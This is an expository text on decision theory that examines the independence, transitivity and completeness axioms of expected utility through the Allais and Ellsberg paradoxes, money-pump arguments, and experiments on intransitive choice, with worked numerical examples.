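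The elicitation procedure would not reveal the problem. This agent is indifferent between a certain million and an 81.65% chance of five million, because 0.8165² × 1.5 is 1. An observer who assumed independence would therefore give five million a utility of 1 and one million a utility of 0.8165. The 89% and 10% gamble would then have an expected utility of about 0.827, so the observer would predict that the agent gambles, but it takes the certain million. To catch the error, the observer would have to test independence, for instance by measuring the same utility with different lotteries.

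A draw from 100 numbered tickets makes the violation easier to see.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 89% million, 10% five million | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| 11% million | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| 10% five million | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical, so independence requires the same decision in both. (This assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome throughout, and not worse for someone who has just turned down a certain million.)

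### Savage's theorem and unknown probabilities

Allais stated the probabilities in his examples, but most decisions come without them. Suppose a planned tram line would shorten the commute from flat A, and Nora does not know how likely it is to open. Savage modelled such decisions with states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might turn out that the agent cannot control, such as the line opening or not opening. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Signing for A is an act that gives Nora a short commute if the line opens and a long one if it does not.

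Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts have the same outcome if the tram line does not open. Nora's preference between them should then depend only on what happens if it does open, so replacing the shared outcome with any other shared outcome should not change her preference.

To find out what Nora believes, we can offer her a prize and let her stake it either on the line opening or on a coin landing heads. If she stakes it on the line, Savage infers that she thinks the line more likely to open than the coin to land heads. For this to work, her choice of bet must not depend on the prize, and her ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state. Savage also assumed that her preferences are complete and transitive, that she strictly prefers some act to another, and that we can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one division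 never overturns a strict preference. This last assumption takes the place of the Archimedean condition. He proved that an agent with such preferences maximises expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even when the resulting act is impossible. Outcomes have to include everything Nora cares about, such as "living in A with a tram line", so she must have preferences about an act that gives her this outcome if the line never opens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this difficulty and another that affects the sure-thing principle. The principle is plausible only if the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit should not treat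 "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. So whoever sets up the model already needs to know some of the agent's beliefs, although the theorem was supposed to derive them from preferences.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate the sure-thing principle in a different way. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of the following bets pays $100 or nothing.

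| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. But a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet they choose, since it loses both single-colour bets and wins both two-colour bets. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

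An expected utility maximiser who wants the $100 prefers red to black only if they assign red a higher probability than black, and prefers black or yellow to red or yellow only if they assign black a higher probability than red. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions, whatever the $100 is worth to them. In Allais's problem, by contrast, the probabilities are fixed and no utilities can account for the preferences.

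These preferences can also be complete and transitive. An agent will have them if it values each bet by its lowest expected utility across all possible mixes of black and yellow balls. If the $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, betting on red is worth 1/3, on black 0, on red or yellow 1/3, and on black or yellow 2/3. A less pessimistic agent, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, will still choose the common pattern as long as the highest gets less than half the weight.

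### The case for independence

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage reported that he had at first chosen the Allais pattern himself, in a version with smaller prizes. He then wrote the problem as a table of tickets and saw that only the first eleven could matter in either choice. Considering only those eleven, he preferred the smaller prize on all of them to the larger prize on ten and nothing on one. He therefore reversed his second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error.

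His report carries some weight, since he could have kept his original preferences but chose not to. But the table alone doesn't settle the matter. Someone else could study it and answer that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they determine whether there is a guaranteed million to give up. It takes experiments to find out whether most people agree with Savage after seeing the table.

A different defence of independence tries to show that violating it leaves agents worse off by their own standards when they make several choices in a row. For example, suppose the agent that squares probabilities gets a million if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the agent learns this and then chooses between a million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million.

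Before the draw, the agent wants to take the million if it gets to choose. That plan guarantees a million, worth 1, while a plan to gamble is worth only 0.9851. But once the agent knows that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, so it will gamble instead.

If the agent can foresee this, it will pay to have the choice taken away. Suppose its utility rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, so that $990,000 for certain is worth 0.99. Since that is more than 0.9851, the agent would pay $10,000 in advance to receive $1 million whichever ticket comes up. It ends up with $990,000, although it could have had the full million on every ticket by paying nothing and taking the million when offered the choice.

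Some agents with the Allais preferences would take the million at the later choice instead. When tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, these agents plan to gamble, because they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, but they change their minds if they reach the later choice. That choice is the same in both versions, so whichever option an agent prefers at that point, it will abandon one of its plans.

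Peter Hammond generalised this argument in the 1970s and 1980s. He showed that, if agents predict their later choices and take them into account, only expected utility maximisers can always carry out a plan they judge best at the start. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson says the main objection to independence is that the Allais and Ellsberg preferences seem rational, and he uses sequences of choices to answer it. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he claims to give compelling arguments of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for the Archimedean condition.

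In the example, the agent also pays to avoid free information. It would choose the million before learning whether the ticket was between 1 and 11, and by its own preferences it is worse off if it has to learn this first. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to turn down free evidence before making a decision.

### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina replied that an agent can avoid these losses by sticking to its plan, which McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent takes the million when it gets to choose, because that was the best plan at the start, and doesn't need to pay the $10,000.

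It is hard to explain why the agent would do so. When the choice arrives, it values the gamble at 1.24 and the million at 1, so taking the million seems to go against its preferences. If it prefers to keep its commitments, gambling has a drawback that we should have included in the outcomes, and we have changed the agent's preferences instead of defending the original ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of a different kind of decision, in which the agent is not really free to choose again later.

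That seems to be the best way to read them, and it limits what either side can conclude. In this example, an agent that violates independence loses nothing if it can settle its whole plan in advance, but it does lose if it has to decide afresh at each step, unless it can give itself a reason to keep to the plan. The argument from sequences therefore counts against the preferences of some agents more than others, whereas independence is supposed to bind every rational agent.

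### Risk as a separate ingredient

Buchak defends the Allais preferences more directly. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, while Bob enjoys every dollar equally but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100. An expected utility theorist has to explain both preferences by saying that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. This explanation fits Alice but not Bob, who cares about the spread of the possible outcomes.

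According to Buchak, beliefs and desires do not determine how someone should trade a guarantee against a chance of something better. Her theory therefore adds a risk function, which converts the probability of getting at least a certain amount into a weight. If the function squares the probability, for example, the coin toss is worth only $25 to Bob. If the weight always equals the probability, her theory reduces to expected utility.

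The Allais pattern is possible in her theory only if raising a probability from 10% to 11% adds less weight than raising it from 99% to 100%. For the squaring agent, the weight increases by 0.0021 in the first case and 0.0199 in the second. If nothing has a utility of 0 and one million has a utility of 1, this agent shows the pattern whenever the utility of five million is between 1.21 and 2.99, not only when it is 1.5.

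Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker one, which applies only when the states have the same order from worst to best under all the acts being compared. Allais's options do not meet this condition, because tickets 12 to 100 are better than ticket 1 in the 89% and 10% gamble but worse in the gamble with an 11% chance of a million.

She also appeals to a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone at any level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would refuse both bets, so expected utility theory describes many cautious people badly. But a defender of expected utility as a standard of rationality can reply that refusing the small bet was the mistake. Buchak's case for calling such caution rational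 therefore has to rest on Bob, and on whether he has any reason to care only about averages.

Buchak's theory has drawbacks too. The squaring agent is one of her risk-weighted maximisers, so it can pay to avoid free information. Buchak accepts this and argues that what is rational for forming beliefs can differ from what is rational for pursuing one's ends. Such an agent can also dislike tossing a coin between two options it finds equally good. The squaring agent values both a certain million and an 81.65% chance of five million at 1, but values a coin toss between them at only about 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 theory by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson that allows the Allais preferences without this dislike of coin tosses.

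### Keeping independence for some mixtures

In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) also keep completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition while giving up full independence, but for a different reason. They imagine a traveller who finds a holiday in Rome exactly as good as $3,000, one in New York as good as $2,950 and one in Barcelona as good as $2,800. He values an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 at $2,900. An expected utility maximiser with these valuations must also value an even chance of Rome or Barcelona at $2,900, and so must prefer New York. But this traveller prefers the even chance of Rome or Barcelona, because he minds risk less when it concerns cities than when it concerns money.

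In their model, outcomes fall into groups called domains. Independence holds for lotteries within a single domain, and for mixtures that change the probability of each domain but not the lottery within it. A further condition governs swaps of equally good lotteries between domains. Preferences that meet all these conditions can be represented in two steps. We first value the lottery within each domain, using that domain's own attitude to risk, and then average these values, weighted by the probability of each domain.

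Suppose the traveller's utility is 0 for $2,800, 0.75 for $2,950 and 1 for $3,000. For gambles over money, we average the utilities in the usual way. For gambles over cities, we can instead raise the utilities to the fourth power, average them, and take the fourth root. An even chance of Rome or Barcelona is then worth about 0.84, more than New York's 0.75.

In Buchak's theory, as in expected utility, replacing one outcome in a lottery with another that is equally good when received for certain never changes the lottery's value. In this model, replacing Rome with $3,000 and Barcelona with $2,800 lowers the lottery's value for the traveller. But the model does not account for the Allais preferences if all the prizes are in one domain, because it assumes expected utility within each domain.

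The domains need not match any obvious categories. Dillenberger and Lu's traveller treats mountain holidays as he treats money, and we learn this only from his choices. Dillenberger and Lu show how to identify the domains, except in some special cases, by testing whether equally good lotteries remain equally good when mixed with a third outcome.

These tests matter to anyone who measures utility in one setting and uses it in another. Dillenberger and Lu cite a 2011 finding by Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum that households are more risk-averse when choosing home insurance than when choosing car insurance. Similarly, the utilities we elicit from Nora with ballots for flats may not predict her choices when the prizes are sums of money, even if we know exactly how much each flat is worth to her.

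## Checking transitivity

In 1955 an academic is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time she gains prestige for a small loss of pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because it pays so much more. Her preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes how a corrupt dean could exploit her preferences by starting her with the full professorship and charging her $20 for each swap.

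| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Assistant | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant | Associate | $40 |
| 3 | Associate | Full | $60 |

She now has what she started with but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her paying for what she could have kept for free.

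### An agent who sees the trades coming

If the academic knows that there will be exactly three offers, she can reason backwards from the last. If she held the associate contract, she would pay to get the full one back. Accepting the second trade would therefore return her to the full professorship $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with the assistant professorship $20 poorer. She prefers the latter, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. Nobody has exploited her, since she has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

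Gustafsson redesigns the pump to exploit her anyway. In one version, the dean repeats any offer she refuses, up to three offers in all. She accepts the final offer whatever has happened before. Reasoning backwards from there, she sees that accepting the first trade leads to the full professorship minus the fee, and refusing it leads to the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even after the fee, so she starts trading and ends up paying for the contract she already had. But the argument assumes that she expects to choose rationally even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, and it isn't clear why she should expect that.

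His preferred version asks for the money at the start. The dean makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free.

She would accept the third offer if it came, so the second is effectively a choice between being an associate professor and being an assistant professor. She would accept the second offer too, so refusing the first would leave her an associate professor. She would rather pay $20 to stay a full professor, even though she could have stayed one for free by refusing all three offers.

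She might protect herself with a rule against any step that could lead to an outcome she would reject from the full list of options. She would never pick the full professorship minus $20 from a list that included it for free, so under this rule she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies with a pump that uses chance. The dean will give her one of the three contracts at random, with equal odds. Before the draw, she can pay him $20 to make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it, for $40. Suppose her preferences are strong enough that she would accept. Then refusing now gives her an equal chance of each contract minus $40, while paying now gives her the same chances minus only $20. Her rule can't help, because both choices lead to outcomes she would reject from the full list.

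| Version | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|
| Three trades in turn | She treats each offer as if it were the last |
| Repeated offers | She reasons backwards, and expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice |
| Payment at the start | She reasons backwards, and expects to choose rationally as long as she has done so until then |
| Contracts by lot | As with payment at the start, and she prefers the same chances at a lower cost |

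All four also assume that she would give up some small amount to swap an option for one she strictly prefers, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what she could keep for free. The versions with foresight assume that her choice should depend only on the options still open to her. Defenders of resolute choice deny this here, as they do for independence. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that offering all the trades at once does not avoid the disputes, because parallel objections apply.

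Finally, Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force an irrational choice in at least one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Otherwise, he says, whether someone is rational would depend on luck. This is reasonable for a standard of rationality, but it gives the academic no practical reason to revise her preferences if she will never meet such a dean.

### Intransitive indifference

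A person can violate transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose someone cares only about how her coffee tastes. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she prefers three to one. She is indifferent between the options in each of the first two pairs, so she has no reason to pay to swap one for the other.

Gustafsson turns these preferences into a strict cycle by letting a coloured ball determine how many lumps she gets.

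| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the ball is red or white, she is indifferent between the results of the first and second gambles. If it is blue, she prefers the three lumps from the first to the one lump from the second. So she should prefer the first gamble to the second, and by the same reasoning the second to the third and the third to the first. The dean can then use this cycle to money-pump her. This argument also assumes that a gamble is better than another if it is at least as good whichever ball comes up and better for some ball. It also requires completeness, which Gustafsson defends with a separate money pump against preferential gaps.

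### The self-torturer and the series of pains

Some philosophers think that certain cycles are reasonable. In 1990 Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he prefers to take the money. At 1,000 he is rich but in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences form a cycle, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

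One reply is that he can tell some neighbouring settings apart, though only indirectly. Setting 1,000 feels different from 0, so there must be a lowest setting that does. The setting just below it feels the same as 0, so he can tell the two apart by comparing each with 0, as Gustafsson suggests for the cups of coffee. This defeats the claim that no step makes any noticeable difference, but the man could still think the difference too small to matter. If the harms added up and each step did less than $10,000 worth, all 1,000 steps would do less than $10 million worth, and he would have no regrets. But a defender of the cycle can deny that the harms add up.

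Quinn thought the man could keep his preferences and should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. That would save him from agony, but when he reaches that point he will still prefer one more step, so he needs the same kind of resolve as McClennen's resolute chooser.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used a related series in the 1990s to argue that even "better than" is not transitive. The series starts with a year of agony. Ten years of slightly milder pain seems worse, and a hundred years of pain slightly milder again seems worse still. The series eventually reaches a mild ache that lasts for an extremely long time. Transitivity implies that the ache is worse than the year of agony, but many people judge it better.

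Some defenders of transitivity distrust that last judgement, because nobody can imagine such lengths of time. In 2003, Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve instead questioned whether the series ever reaches the ache. Suppose, for example, that the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by d/(d + 1), where d is its duration in years. A year at intensity 100 then has a badness of 50, and ten years at intensity 90 has a badness of about 82, which is worse. But a pain of intensity 80 never has a badness above 80, however long it lasts, so the next step fails. The series can continue only if the reductions get smaller and smaller, and the intensity will never fall below 81.

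Someone who ranks pains by this formula agrees that, for any pain, some slightly milder one would be worse if it lasted long enough. They also agree that no mild ache is worse than the year of agony. Their ranking is transitive and continuous, so the two judgements are compatible with both conditions. But the formula has the ugly consequence that a second century of agony adds only about a hundredth as much badness as the first year did. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must find a different formula or give up one of the judgements.

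### Redescribing the outcomes

Some apparent cycles disappear when we describe the outcomes more fully. In John Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are transitive once we separate the two outcomes that "staying at home" covers. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

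As with the diner and the steak tartare, transitivity would rule out nothing if outcomes could be redescribed without limit. The academic could say that a full professorship chosen over an associate one is a different outcome from a full professorship turned down for an assistant one. She could also escape the money pump by saying that she dislikes paying for a contract she could have kept for free.

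Gustafsson sets the limit by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice can rationally care whether he is a coward, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. If he still preferred mountaineering to staying at home when staying involved no cowardice, his preferences would form a real cycle, and the money pump would work on him.

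To apply transitivity, we need a view about which differences a rational person may care about, and transitivity does not supply one. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, says that the role of transitivity should depend on what a model is for, and rejects the idea that one true theory of rationality could settle whether transitivity holds.

A current dispute in statistics concerns redescription. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let a patient die on the standard treatment when the drug would have saved them. To represent this preference, the doctor's utility function has to depend on both what happens to the patient and what would have happened under the other treatment. Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud object that such counterfactual utilities can violate transitivity. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that these utilities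 can recommend absurd choices.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's example is Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the utility function gives 1 point for choosing the more dangerous gun and surviving when the safer one would have killed you, and half a point for choosing the safer gun and surviving when the other would have killed you. If the two results are independent, the more dangerous gun scores 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42 of a point on average. The safer gun scores half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, so maximising expected utility means choosing the more dangerous gun.

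*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a judge who either releases an arrestee or demands cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for 6/42 of arrestees but causes one for 5/42. A judge who considers causing harm much worse than failing to prevent it could reasonably choose release, although slightly more people would be rearrested.

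Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions if the description of each outcome includes the results of all the available decisions. If we describe only what actually happened, the same preferences can be intransitive. The proof shows that these preferences can be coherent, but not which differences between outcomes should matter. A judge has a reason to care about causing harm, whereas someone playing Russian roulette has no reason to care which gun they survived. The fuller description also makes the model harder to apply. We never see what both treatments would have done to the same patient, so we can't determine the expected value of many of these utility functions from any data.

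### Testing purchases

Before we can test someone's actual choices, we need to fix how we describe the outcomes. With shopping data, economists usually take an outcome to be a basket of goods. If Nora buys one basket when another would have cost no more, they infer that the first is at least as good for her. If the other would have cost less, they infer that the first is strictly better, since she could have bought the other and had money left for more.

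| | Coffee | Tea | Packets she buys | She spends | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | €10 | €8 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | €10 | €8 |

Each week Nora could have bought the other week's basket for €2 less. Her first purchase implies that she strictly prefers the week 1 basket, and her second implies the reverse, so no utility function can explain both if she always wants more. There would be no conflict if she had bought 1 coffee and 8 teas in week 2. That basket also costs €10 in week 2, but it would have cost €17 in week 1, so her first purchase doesn't show that she prefers the week 1 basket to it.

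The purchases in the table fail the general test, which is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that a finite record of purchases passes this test if and only if it can be explained by a utility function under which the consumer always wants more. We can then choose a function that is continuous and concave, which means that the utility of a blend of two baskets is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

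The proof gives each purchase a utility and a positive value per euro. For Nora's consistent purchases, call the utilities U₁ and U₂ and the values per euro w₁ and w₂. They must satisfy

U₂ ≤ U₁ + w₁(17 − 10) and U₁ ≤ U₂ + w₂(8 − 10).

We can set both values per euro to 1, U₁ to 0 and U₂ to 3. The utility of a basket with c packets of coffee and t of tea is then the smaller of c + 2t − 10 and 2c + t − 7. Nora's week 1 basket scores 0, and no other basket she could have bought for €10 that week scores more. Her week 2 basket scores 3, also the highest score she could have reached that week. For the contradictory purchases in the table, the same method would require U₁ to be less than U₂ and U₂ to be less than U₁.

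That contradiction involves only two baskets, so it isn't the cycle of three that would violate transitivity. With only two goods, a longer cycle never appears without a direct contradiction between two purchases. The article *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?* identifies when transitivity adds anything to the two-purchase test. For a finite record, this depends on a condition we can check for every three sets of prices, each divided by total spending. A household can therefore pass every test its purchases allow without having had a chance to reveal a longer cycle.

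### Cycles in repeated choices

Experimenters can look for cycles directly. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce them.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble showed its prize as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chances and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. He screened 18 Harvard students for this pattern and kept eight, who then chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs twenty times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%.

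Tversky counted an option as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight students had cycles by this measure, and he judged five of the results statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even when her preferences never do. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom that day. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the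 coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

If someone switches between transitive rankings like this, the rate at which they choose x over y plus the rate at which they choose y over z, minus the rate at which they choose x over z, can't exceed 1. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15. But with twenty choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit by a statistically significant amount. When they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, again only one student did so, on two of the sets.

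Their test can miss cycles too. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who makes three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse. Every round is cyclic, but the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34, or 0.98, which is within the limit. Birnbaum therefore looks at whole patterns of choices and repeats each choice within a session. He assumes that preferences stay fixed during a session, so if someone gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is an error. This lets him estimate the error rate and correct for it.

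Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, applied this method to 220 people, using gambles designed to produce cycles. About 3% of the preference patterns were intransitive after the correction. He concedes that a sceptic might think this too few to base a theory on. In an earlier study he had 22 people make each choice 60 times, and seven showed some evidence of intransitive behaviour. So a group can look almost perfectly transitive even if a minority of its members have real cycles.

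*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments, using the statistical method that Regenwetter and his co-authors recommend. People were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to assess each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's explanation that his students violated transitivity because they compared the gambles one feature at a time.

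### What response times add

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the speed of each choice to separate errors from preferences. People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and to make more errors when they are nearly indifferent, so errors should tend to be slow. If someone usually chooses x over y, the method counts this as a real preference only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y.

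The adviser with three classrooms shows why this helps. She prefers the alumni centre to the library on Mondays and Fridays, when they are next to each other in her ranking. On Wednesdays the library comes first and the alumni centre last. If a bigger gap in the ranking means a stronger preference, her less common choice is the faster one, so she fails the test. In general, the utility differences in each daily ranking add up to zero around the cycle. Their averages across days therefore also add up to zero, so they cannot all favour the next option in the cycle. Passing the test for every pair would require them all to do so, which means no mixture of transitive rankings can pass it for every pair in a cycle.

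Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing sets of choices between lotteries, from 60 and 30 people. Of the possible cycles for which the test identified every preference, on average 19% were intransitive in one data set and 14% in the other. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same participant chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%, and all three preferences passed the test. Another participant had a similar cycle, but one of its preferences failed the test, so that cycle might have been noise.

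No model with transitive preferences and noise can produce such results if stronger preferences lead to faster choices and the noise averages zero. But the proof treats the choice rates and response times as known. In the example, each rate comes from about twenty trials, so 60% means roughly twelve choices against eight. Both experiments also used lotteries picked to provoke cycles. The results are good evidence that some people have intransitive preferences, but not that a fifth or a seventh of everyday choices form cycles.

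Transitivity may nonetheless be a bigger problem for expected utility than the attention paid to Allais suggests. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the conditions behind expected utility together, one person at a time. For the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small compared with departures from completeness and transitivity, from the principle that better chances of more money are preferable, or from both. The comparison does not isolate transitivity, but it counts against relaxing independence alone to make expected utility describe people better, since most of the misfit would remain.

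## Checking completeness

Suppose Nora could become a lawyer on €60,000 a year or a clarinettist in an orchestra on €40,000. After months of thought, she prefers neither career to the other. The law firm then raises its offer to €60,500. She prefers this to the original offer, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra.

If she had been indifferent between the original jobs, transitivity would have made the raise decisive, like the €10 discount on flat A. The raise wasn't decisive, and she preferred neither of the original jobs, so she has a preferential gap. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

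The argument assumes transitivity, and someone could give that up instead of completeness. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers a person who prefers a free trip to Boston to one that costs $1, but seems to be indifferent between each of these and a free trip to Austin. If the indifference is real, their preferences may be complete, but they are not transitive. No utility function can represent the preferences, whether they are incomplete or intransitive.

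### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Perhaps Nora has a ranking and hasn't discovered it. She would then have to be uncertain about her own preference. Uncertainty about how the careers would turn out is not enough to explain her hesitation, because an expected utility maximiser averages over that uncertainty, and €500 would break a tie between the averages.

Whether that is possible depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson takes it to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums in advance. On this account, Nora's preferences can be complete even if she has never considered some pairs of careers. But if she compares two careers carefully and no ranking emerges, there is no hidden ranking to discover. She may still be unsure which career would be better for her, but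 that uncertainty is about her welfare, not her preferences.

John Broome has suggested that such cases involve vagueness. Nora would clearly prefer the orchestra if the law job paid €10,000, and the law job if it paid €300,000. At some salaries in between, it may be vague whether she prefers law, just as it is vague how much hair a man must lose to be bald. Every way of drawing a sharp line gives her a complete ranking, but nothing makes one line the right one. A defender of completeness could therefore say that she has some complete ranking, but not which utility function is hers.

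Ruth Chang argues that two careers can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Applied to Nora, her argument starts with a law job clearly worse than the orchestra and raises its salary one euro at a time. Chang finds it implausible that a single small raise could make two comparable jobs incomparable, so she would conclude that the law job at €60,000 is still comparable with the orchestra. Someone who explains such cases by vagueness can reply that the same reasoning would show that no man ever becomes bald by losing one hair at a time. Parity rules out a utility function just as incomparability does, because neither job is at least as good as the other.

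More thought could help Nora if she has a ranking she hasn't discovered, but it may never lead her to rank one career first if her preferences are vague or the careers are on a par.

### A money pump for gaps

Suppose Nora has the law job at €60,000, and a recruiter makes her two offers that she knows about in advance.

1. She may swap the law job for the orchestra. She doesn't prefer the law job, so her preferences allow the swap.
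2. She may then swap the orchestra for the law job at €59,500. A cut of €500 is no more decisive for her than a raise of €500, so her preferences allow this too.

If she accepts both swaps, she ends up in the same law job with €500 a year less. If she had been indifferent between the original jobs, she would have refused the second swap and avoided this loss.

Her preferences allow this loss without forcing it on her. She might keep the orchestra job, and then the recruiter has gained nothing. Gustafsson accepts this, and argues that a rational agent would refuse the first swap. It could leave her with something worse than the law job at €60,000 and could not lead to anything she prefers to it. He then constructs a second pump that exploits this caution. The recruiter makes up to four offers and stops when Nora accepts one:

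1. the law job at €59,500;
2. the law job at €59,000;
3. the orchestra at €40,000;
4. the orchestra at €39,500.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job at €60,000. But she reasons backwards from the fourth offer, the orchestra job at €39,500. She can't rank it against the law job at €60,000, so she might accept or refuse it. If she refused the third offer, the orchestra job at €40,000, she could therefore end up with the same job at €39,500, and couldn't get anything she prefers to it at €40,000. So she would accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she would be choosing between the law job at €59,000 and the orchestra job at €40,000, and might choose either. If she refused the first offer, the law job at €59,500, she could therefore end up with the law job at €59,000, and couldn't get anything she prefers to it at €59,500. So she accepts the first offer,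 and earns €500 a year less than if she had refused all four.

### A policy that avoids the loss

Nora can avoid both pumps by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the first pump, once she has given up the law job at €60,000, she will not accept it at €59,500. In the second, she knows that if she refuses the orchestra at €40,000, she will not take it at €39,500. So she can safely refuse the first offer, because she will end up with either the orchestra at €40,000 or the law job at €60,000.

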